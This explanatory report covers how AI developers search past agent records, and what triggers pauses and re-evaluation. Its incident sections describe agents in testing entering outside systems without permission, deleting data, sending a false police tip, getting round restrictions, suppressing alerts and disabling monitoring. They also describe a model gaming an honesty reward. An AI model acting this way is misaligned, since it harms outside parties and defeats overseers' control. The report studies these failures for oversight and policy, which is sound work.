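In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to search past records of their own AI agents. Most of the events they found happened in testing or internal use, not in products customers were using, so these events fall at the edge of post-market monitoring or outside it.

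### The steps of a search

1. Define the event so that a reviewer can recognise it in a record. "The model entered an outside system without permission" works, but "the model misbehaved" is too vague.
2. Choose the records, and stop any automatic deletion. A platform that keeps raw data for 30 days, like the one tested at two NHS trusts, may have nothing left to search.
3. Filter them cheaply, for example by looking for web addresses.
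4. Review what remains, usually with an AI model first and then with people.
5. Check what the filter missed.
6. Notify the people and companies affected, who may not know that anything happened.
7. Disclose the findings, along with which records the search covered.

The losses in steps 2 to 4 multiply:

share of cases found = share in the chosen records × share that pass the filter × share that reviewers recognise

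Suppose the records chosen for the search contain 80% of all cases, the filter passes 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the cases they see. The search then finds about 65% of all cases. If the provider tests only its filter and its reviewers, it will estimate 81%, because those tests don't account for the 20% of cases in records it didn't search.

### What Anthropic's first search left out

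Anthropic searched for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run. The transcripts came from tests of hacking ability in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic made public on 30 July 2026.

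In August, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed while they were gathering transcripts to share with METR. The models in these runs also had internet access, and one transcript contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic has notified everyone affected, but it could not have told those affected in January until about seven months after the incident.

| Model | What it did | Runs |
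|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Affected 15 outside systems and reached a security company's database | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | 4 |
| An internal research model | Entered unrelated outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | 1 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | 1 |

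The same outside partner had built all the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

Anthropic says the omission happened because the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly led it to rely on a search by AI agents. The choice of records was also weak because it depended on what staff believed about internet access, and a wrong belief about internet access had caused the incidents. It would be safer to include every record unless independent evidence, such as a log of network traffic, rules out an incident. A provider can also compare its transcripts with the list of jobs its computers ran and investigate any job without a transcript.

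### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage searched for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. One person spending two minutes on each of these would have needed about 170 years.

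The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known incidents is a useful check, but with only four, all found, the 95% interval for the search's detection rate runs from 40% to 100%. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. A provider could learn more by planting invented incidents of many kinds in the records. If the search found all of 50 planted incidents, the lower limit would rise to 93%, at least for incidents that resemble the planted ones.

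Anthropic has also tested how well its monitors would have handled the three incidents it disclosed in July. A new type of monitor that reviews transcripts after the event caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. The second stage of the large search did find it, but an AI reviewer could still overlook a similar one.

The total number of runs searched is a poor basis for estimating how common such incidents are. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, but many of those runs could not have reached the internet. The first search found six incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. This rate is a better measure because it mostly counts runs in which an incident was possible.

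### Lesser events and a false police tip

A search for serious cases leaves out lesser ones. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

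In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's October report, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay matters more than the outcome because an innocent person could have come under suspicion in those two months if an officer had taken the tip seriously.

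### Why Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was the reasoning Claude wrote as it worked, in which it regularly called the real internet a simulation.

Anthropic now thinks that this reasoning was biased, meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also calls the behaviour reckless, because the models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to this conclusion:

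- Staff restarted the model from points in the middle of the run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.
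- They examined the model's internal activity, which weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

The comparison with separate copies is the most persuasive, because the model and the evidence were the same and only the context differed.

The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When staff added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. In the original run, the research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns. Its restraint may therefore have been luck, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript alone.

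The original explanation was partly right but incomplete. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The configuration mistake gave the models access, but their behaviour determined what they did with it. Correcting only the network settings would not change how the models behave if another mistake gives them access.

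Anthropic says it should not have made claims as strong as it did about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Anthropic was still right to publish early, because those affected needed to know. A first disclosure can report which systems a model reached and when, and leave the explanation of why until someone has tested it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

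On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The letter relies on public reporting, including a technical account in which Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers.

The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of this incident and of any earlier one in which a model or agent had entered a system without permission. They warned that courts could impose sanctions if it did not. The demand protects the evidence needed for a look-back search, but it doesn't require the company to do one.

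In September, OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German-language wiki. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers a separate set of reports about its models. According to the lawsuit California later filed, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can interfere with monitoring, a company searching its records also has to check those records for gaps.

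### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under general state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and of misleading people about it.

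The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the full allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff has yet to prove. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

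In the most widely repeated allegation, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. News reports differ on how many of these incidents were already public. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the claim as 28 disclosed out of at least 80, which would leave at least 52 undisclosed. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 incidents that OpenAI never made public, but includes the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI itself announced that break-in in July, so the incidents Mills counts cannot all have been undisclosed.

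Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He says it also failed to give details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

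OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, which included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He did not address the figure of 80 in the statement.

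That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic counted cases in which a model entered an outside system, and grouped four runs against the same target as one incident. "Loss of control" could cover far more, including agents that never left OpenAI's own network. Without a common definition and the number of test runs at each company, nobody can tell whose agents escape more often.

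Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Penalties under the unfair competition law are $2,500 per defendant per violation, according to Mills. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

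### Outside investigators

An outside investigator can check whether a company chose the right records and interpreted them fairly. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two parties can extend it.

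METR was to investigate all four incidents, but Anthropic published its own assessment before METR had any findings to report. By then, preparing the transcripts for METR had already led staff to the missing set. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check Anthropic's interpretation of the most serious case.

METR could test several of Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic says that none of the incidents involved coordination between agents, attempts to hide evidence or goals beyond the assigned task. These findings are reassuring, but Anthropic was assessing its own models and has already had to revise one explanation.

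Some evidence lies outside a developer's records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its work with Mythos 5. Anthropic's assessment does not cover that incident, but the company plans to study the transcripts. A complete search of past records would require every organisation that runs a model before release to cooperate.

Mills reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI said four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The evaluators may help catch future incidents, but the announcement does not establish how many have already occurred.

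### Should monitoring duties cover testing?

Monitoring rules usually start when a product goes on the market. That makes sense for a chest X-ray reader, which can't harm a patient while its maker runs it on stored images. But an AI agent can harm outsiders during testing if its environment is connected to the internet, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent may also be more dangerous during testing than after release, because developers remove safeguards to measure what it can do.

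Drug regulation offers a precedent for requiring reports during testing, since companies must report serious unexpected reactions in clinical trials, before a medicine goes on sale. Existing AI laws only partly cover testing, and commentators disagree about whether they required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta's office had to subpoena information that it might have received automatically under a reporting duty.

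The case against a broad duty is that tests are supposed to expose failures. If every failure went to a regulator, developers might run fewer dangerous tests or keep fewer records, and the public would be less safe. In a letter that raises a similar problem, the Iowa Attorney General asks OpenAI to stop evaluations that push models towards advanced hacking until the company can show that it controls them. Stopping those tests would prevent another escape of this kind, but OpenAI would learn less about its models' abilities before releasing them.

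A workable rule would require a developer to report within days any case where an agent reached a system outside the developer's own without permission, whether or not the developer could show harm and whether or not the model was on sale. The developer would list in the report which records it had searched for similar cases, and give the results in a later report. It would record failures that stayed inside the test environment internally and open those records to an outside auditor. Developers would have had to report all four of Anthropic's incidents and the break-in at Hugging Face, as well as the false tip to the Philadelphia police if the website's rules forbade it. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so the rule would also have to require keeping network logs and checking them during every test.

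## What triggers a new evaluation and what happens next

Re-evaluation triggers, which oblige someone to test a system again, are of four kinds.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | A yearly review | Slow decline that no single case reveals | Harm that occurs between reviews |
| A change to the system | A new software version | Faults that an update introduces | Faults that develop while the software stays the same, and updates that nobody announces |
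| A change in use or surroundings | A new scanner, or use on children | A mismatch between the system and its new conditions | Changes that nobody reports to the people in charge of the AI |
| An event or alarm | A death, or a statistical alarm for drift | Problems that nobody predicted | Failures that nobody notices |

At the Mayo Clinic, an annual review found that the algorithm that outlines arteries was failing on images from new CT scanners. If a fault starts at a random time, the next review is on average six months away with yearly reviews and about six weeks away with quarterly ones. A rule requiring a test for every new scanner could have exposed the problem before the first patient was scanned, but only if the people who bought the scanners had told the people who ran the algorithm.

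### Updates that a regulator has approved in advance

The FDA normally requires a new application before a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. That is slow for software that its maker wants to retrain several times a year. Since 2022, American law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan has three parts:

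- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol that specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

A hypothetical chest X-ray reader for adults detects 91% of tuberculosis cases and correctly clears 82% of healthy people. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the new version detects at least 90% of cases and clears at least 80% of healthy people in a fixed test. The retrained version gets 93% and 81%, so the maker can release it without a new application. A version that got 95% and 77% would catch more cases but clear too few healthy people, so the maker could not release it under the plan.

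Suppose the maker adapts the software to read children's X-rays, and it performs better on them than on adults' X-rays. This update is still outside the plan because it changes whom the device is for, so the maker has to apply again.

The protection depends on what the protocol tests. Lunit's updated software would have passed a test of how well it distinguished sick people from healthy ones, but a test at the cut-off clinics were using would have revealed the surge in referrals. The protocol should also compare each update with the original device. If each version is allowed to be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower a detection rate from 91% to 81% without any of them failing a test.

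### The European test for a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

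The retrained X-ray reader would probably not need a new assessment in Europe if the provider had documented the retraining beforehand. The version for children would need one. An unplanned security patch that does not affect the system's accuracy or safeguards would not need one.

The American exception is similar to the European one but requires the FDA to approve the maker's plan. For most uses in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so it can make planned changes without any outsider agreeing that they are safe. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as a bank that retrains a credit model, takes on the provider's duties.

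The postponement of the high-risk rules also gives providers an incentive to leave old systems unchanged, even when a redesign would make them safer. A system already on the market stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The European Union said it postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late.

### When a report on a general-purpose model needs an update

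The EU Code of Practice requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the AI Office a safety report on each model. Providers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies, gives three examples: further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

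The code also requires a provider to consider an update every six months for its most capable models. OpenAI lists three cases in which it will not consider one necessary: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities needs careful reading, because a model can become more dangerous even if its provider doesn't change it. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools and techniques for getting results out of the same model. A provider that looked only for changes it had made would miss this added risk and skip a six-monthly update that was needed.

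### Triggers in company frameworks

The leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies shared several features in 2025, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and oversight arrangements. The details differ, and some have since changed.

| Company | Capability trigger | Time trigger | Who decides |
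|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | Six-monthly check under the EU code | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic | Listed capabilities call for stronger safeguards, but no longer for an automatic pause | A risk report every three to six months | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
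| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | A warning score set below each "critical capability level" | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | Internal governance bodies |

All three companies have signed the EU code, so a serious incident can oblige any of them to reassess a model sold in Europe.

Two of the companies used to have more exact triggers. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Anthropic's earlier policy used a fourfold increase or six months. Anthropic had also promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might end up less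 safe if one careful developer paused while others continued.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, requires safeguards at the Critical level whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

In November 2026 OpenAI described further triggers that depend on a model's stage of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

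Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can follow what it does, partly by replaying records from the company's coding agent. Internal release matters because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use.

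These reviews take place regardless of capability test results, so they also cover models whose abilities the tests underestimated. Their weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as passing, though it does sometimes fail a model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

### Setting a threshold from costs

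An alarm is rarely certain, so a deployer needs to know how likely a real fault must be before stopping is worthwhile. The basic rule is to act when

probability of a real fault × harm avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose a hospital's software for reading chest X-rays may have developed a fault, and finding out will take a day. If the fault is real, using the software normally that day will cause £50,000 of harm. Switching it off avoids all of that harm but costs £5,000 in overtime. Warning radiologists to check every result costs £1,000 and avoids half the harm.

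A warning costs £1,000 and avoids £25,000 of harm if the software is faulty, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 4% (1,000 ÷ 25,000). Switching the software off instead costs another £4,000 and avoids another £25,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile above 16% (4,000 ÷ 25,000). Below 4%, the hospital should only investigate.

The probability depends on the alarm. Suppose the software has a real fault on one day in 200, and the detector raises an alarm on 80% of those days and on 5% of normal days. After an alarm, the probability of a real fault is

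(0.005 × 0.80) ÷ (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 7.4%

The hospital should warn its radiologists but leave the software on. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to 56% and the hospital should switch the software off. An alarm from a single detector that gave false alarms on only 1% of normal days would put the probability at 29%, which is high enough to justify switching the software off.

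When the possible harm is very large, the rule favours stopping on weak evidence. If pausing an AI training job for an hour costs $20,000 and would prevent an escape that does $20 million of damage, a developer should pause even when 99.8% of such alarms are false. OpenAI describes a rule of this kind in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitors identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

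The estimate of harm is the weak point, because nobody has good figures for the damage an escaped agent might do. The estimate also depends on whose losses count. In the training example, the developer should pause once the probability of an escape exceeds 0.1%. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage and ignored the rest, it would wait until the probability exceeded 1%.

### Responses, from mild to severe

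1. Investigate. The system stays in use while staff check logs and versions and repeat earlier tests.
2. Warn users. The provider tells them what to look out for, or how to compensate, for example with a new cut-off.
3. Restrict. The deployer switches the system off for some patients or scanners, or the provider removes a capability, as Anthropic did when it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.
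4. Roll back. The provider restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
5. Retrain. The provider corrects the model itself, which creates a new version and so calls for a new evaluation.
6. Recall. The provider formally corrects or withdraws the product, as with Waymo's robotaxis.

The list is in order of severity, but a provider will often need to take the steps in a different order. A rollback may take a day and retraining may take months, so it makes sense to roll back first. However, rolling back may reopen security holes that the newer version had closed.

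Developers can also roll back a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, changed the training environments (the practice tasks and their scoring) and resumed from an earlier copy. The loss was small because Anthropic caught the problem within days.

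### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work more than once in 2026. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

| Pause | What set it off | What the company rechecked | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, about a month: changes to training environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could fix them | The environments in use, of which it flagged over 10% | Each repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review |
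| OpenAI, summer, two weeks: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a model called Astra might be Critical | Isolation of research systems and coverage of monitoring | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, August: hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Recent transcripts and the isolation of test environments | Software that detects escape attempts, and new rules for outside testers |
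| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | How the agent got out | Blocks at two independent layers |
| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining of its next model | No incident | Security of the model's weights, and alignment | The company's satisfaction with its progress |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's summer pause was the company's first over safety, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. The reason for the pause is unclear. OpenAI's announcement lists the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

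The pause also ended in stages. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The largest planned training run remained on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour. Resuming the least risky work first is sensible, because each step tests the new safeguards before riskier work depends on them. OpenAI estimates that one safeguard, monitoring, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

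The September episode tested those safeguards within weeks. An agent working on a search task used a fault in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If the alarm counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the company did not meet the 30-minute rule in the rule's first public test.

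OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would have saved little time in September, because most of the delay came before anyone stopped the job. Jobs now also stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which is a more useful change.

Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest conditions for resuming, because every repaired environment had to pass the new review. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

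The November delay is the hardest to judge from outside because neither the starting point nor the standard for resuming is public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Nothing published so far rules that out, though a false claim would be a serious risk for a company that had just sold shares to the public.

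Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is a simple fixed-date trigger, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check it.

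### Who should set the triggers

The argument against letting companies set their own triggers is that a pause costs them money, while other people bear much of the harm from continuing. Companies can also reach opposite conclusions in similar circumstances. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some evaluations and training, so the companies' actions differed less than their statements.

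Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Internal oversight may not provide that pacing. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the non-profit meant to control OpenAI is not supervising it closely enough and may lack the staff and access to do so, though the group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

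The usual objection to triggers set outside the company is that they go out of date. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because even companies' own triggers have become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework 16 months after adopting it. A legislature would have taken longer, and the EU had to amend the AI Act before its main high-risk rules took effect. A law that set a trigger at a fixed amount of computing power in 2024 could now miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous.

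Companies are free to revise their triggers, so they have also been able to drop inconvenient ones. Anthropic removed its promise to pause, then voluntarily delayed a model nine months later. The delay shows that a company can act without a rule, but nobody could have counted on that happening.

Amodei now wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and agrees with Amodei that legal liability is not enough without regulation.

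The objection that triggers will become outdated applies mainly to capability thresholds. Triggers such as "an agent reached an outside system without permission" and "staff are about to start using a new model" will mean much the same in five years. A law could fix such triggers now and leave the capability thresholds to a procedure for revising them.

The American change control plan offers a model for that procedure. The developer would propose the thresholds, the tests and the conditions for resuming work, and a regulator would approve them. The developer could then act quickly within the plan but could not loosen it alone. Evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, could check whether a trigger had been met. The main difficulty is that nobody has a test of whether an AI agent will stay under control that is as good as the test against known diagnoses that the FDA can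 require of software that reads X-rays. OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is still working towards safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation. Until such arguments exist, a regulator would be approving a plan whose tests might miss a loss of control, the failure the plan most needs to prevent.

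## How stress tests for safety and resilience are designed

A benchmark score is an average over many cases, so it barely changes when a system fails badly on rare ones. If software that reads chest X-rays catches 91% of tuberculosis cases on normal images but only 40% on badly underexposed ones, and 2% of images are underexposed, it still catches 90% overall. A stress test on only the underexposed images measures the 40% rate directly.

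Real systems also do worse on dangerous cases than their averages suggest. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its answers to respiratory questions overall, and in 8% of its answers for high-risk cases. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for AI agents because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise score well.

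### The steps of a stress test

1. Name the hazard. For the X-ray software, it might be clearing a person who has tuberculosis because the image is poor.
2. Choose severe but plausible conditions. An old portable machine can easily underexpose an image. A completely black image is less useful because any clinic would notice it.
3. Raise the severity in steps, to find the point at which the system starts to fail.
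4. Set the pass mark in advance. Here, the software may wrongly clear at most 12 of every 100 people with tuberculosis at any step.
5. Run enough trials at each step.
6. Record how the system fails as well as how often.

The invented results below are for two products, per 100 people with tuberculosis.

| Exposure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91 caught, 9 cleared | 91 caught, 9 cleared |
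| Half of normal | 86 caught, 11 cleared, 3 images rejected | 86 caught, 8 cleared, 6 images rejected |
| A quarter of normal | 40 caught, 55 cleared, 5 images rejected | 40 caught, 6 cleared, 54 images rejected |

The products catch the same number of cases at every step. But at the lowest exposure, product A sends 55 sick people home, while product B flags almost all the cases it can't read for a new image, so only product B passes. If the maker of product A had chosen the test after seeing the results, it could have ended the test at half exposure and reported a pass.

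*ReliabilityBench* (2026) stresses AI agents in two ways at once, by altering their tasks and by introducing faults in their tools. Light alterations replace words with synonyms or change date formats, while medium ones add distractions and corrections halfway through. The test repeats each level of alteration with and without tool faults, since an agent may cope with either problem alone but not with both. It runs each combination only twice per task, too few times to estimate how often an agent fails at a particular task.

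### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A system that passes all 300 trials could still fail about once in 100 uses. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this approximate upper limit on the failure rate.

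| Trials | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

The limit applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred passes on underexposed images say nothing about images of patients who moved.

The trials must also be independent, but often they aren't. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study used 16 versions of each of 60 patient descriptions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool did not send the patient to an emergency department. But all 64 responses came from four descriptions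 of two conditions, and 28 of the 33 failures concerned an asthma attack. The result is good evidence that the tool handled that asthma case badly, but weak evidence of how it handles emergencies in general.

The same caution applies to good results. In an additional test, the tool made no such mistakes in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. The highest plausible failure rate is 2.3% if those responses are 128 independent trials, but 53% if the versions of each emergency are so alike that there are effectively only four. The true limit is somewhere in between.

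### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration that ordinary test scores are not enough. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score barely predicted how it would do under stress.

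The team found similar differences among ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. A provider that retrains a model therefore needs to repeat the stress tests, even if the new version matches the old one's benchmark score.

### Altered and missing inputs

A basic test of behaviour changes part of the input that should not affect the answer, or removes a part the answer depends on. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did both with multiple-choice medical questions. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. Random guessing would get 20% of these right. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5, one of six models they tested.

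| Change to the question | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 38% |
| Answer options reordered | 71% | 32% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 91% | 20% |

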